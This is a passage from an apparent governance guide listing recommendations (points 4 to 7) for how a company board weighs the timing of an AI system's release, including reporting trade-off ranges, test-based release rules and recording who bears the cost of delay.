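4. *Report ranges.* The report to the board should give the trade-off rate from each method, with and without correction. This is a proposal, but it costs almost nothing.

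5. *Find out where the choice changes.* In the example, the board needs to know that waiting is better if the trade-off rate is below 2.5 points a week. It can then ask whether anyone's range crosses that line. Commey's results support agreeing on the ranges first, although they come from a theoretical model and not from a company.

6. *Choose a rule if new evidence is on the way.* Bostrom models a developer that tests its system each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The best policy launches early after repeated passes and waits after failures, and it does better than any fixed date. For a company, this means writing down which test results would bring the release forward or push it back. The benefit exists only in the model so far, and it depends on managers acting on the results.

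7. *Record who bears the delay.* A 12-week wait may cost the company revenue, leave paying customers with the old model and hardly affect partners with early access. Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory weighing its own cost of delay may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. The opposite can also happen. Bostrom points out that if the people who control a launch are neither very old nor very ill, they may keep postponing it at the expense of those who are. The record should therefore list each group's wait and loss, and say whose losses the weights include. This too is a proposal.
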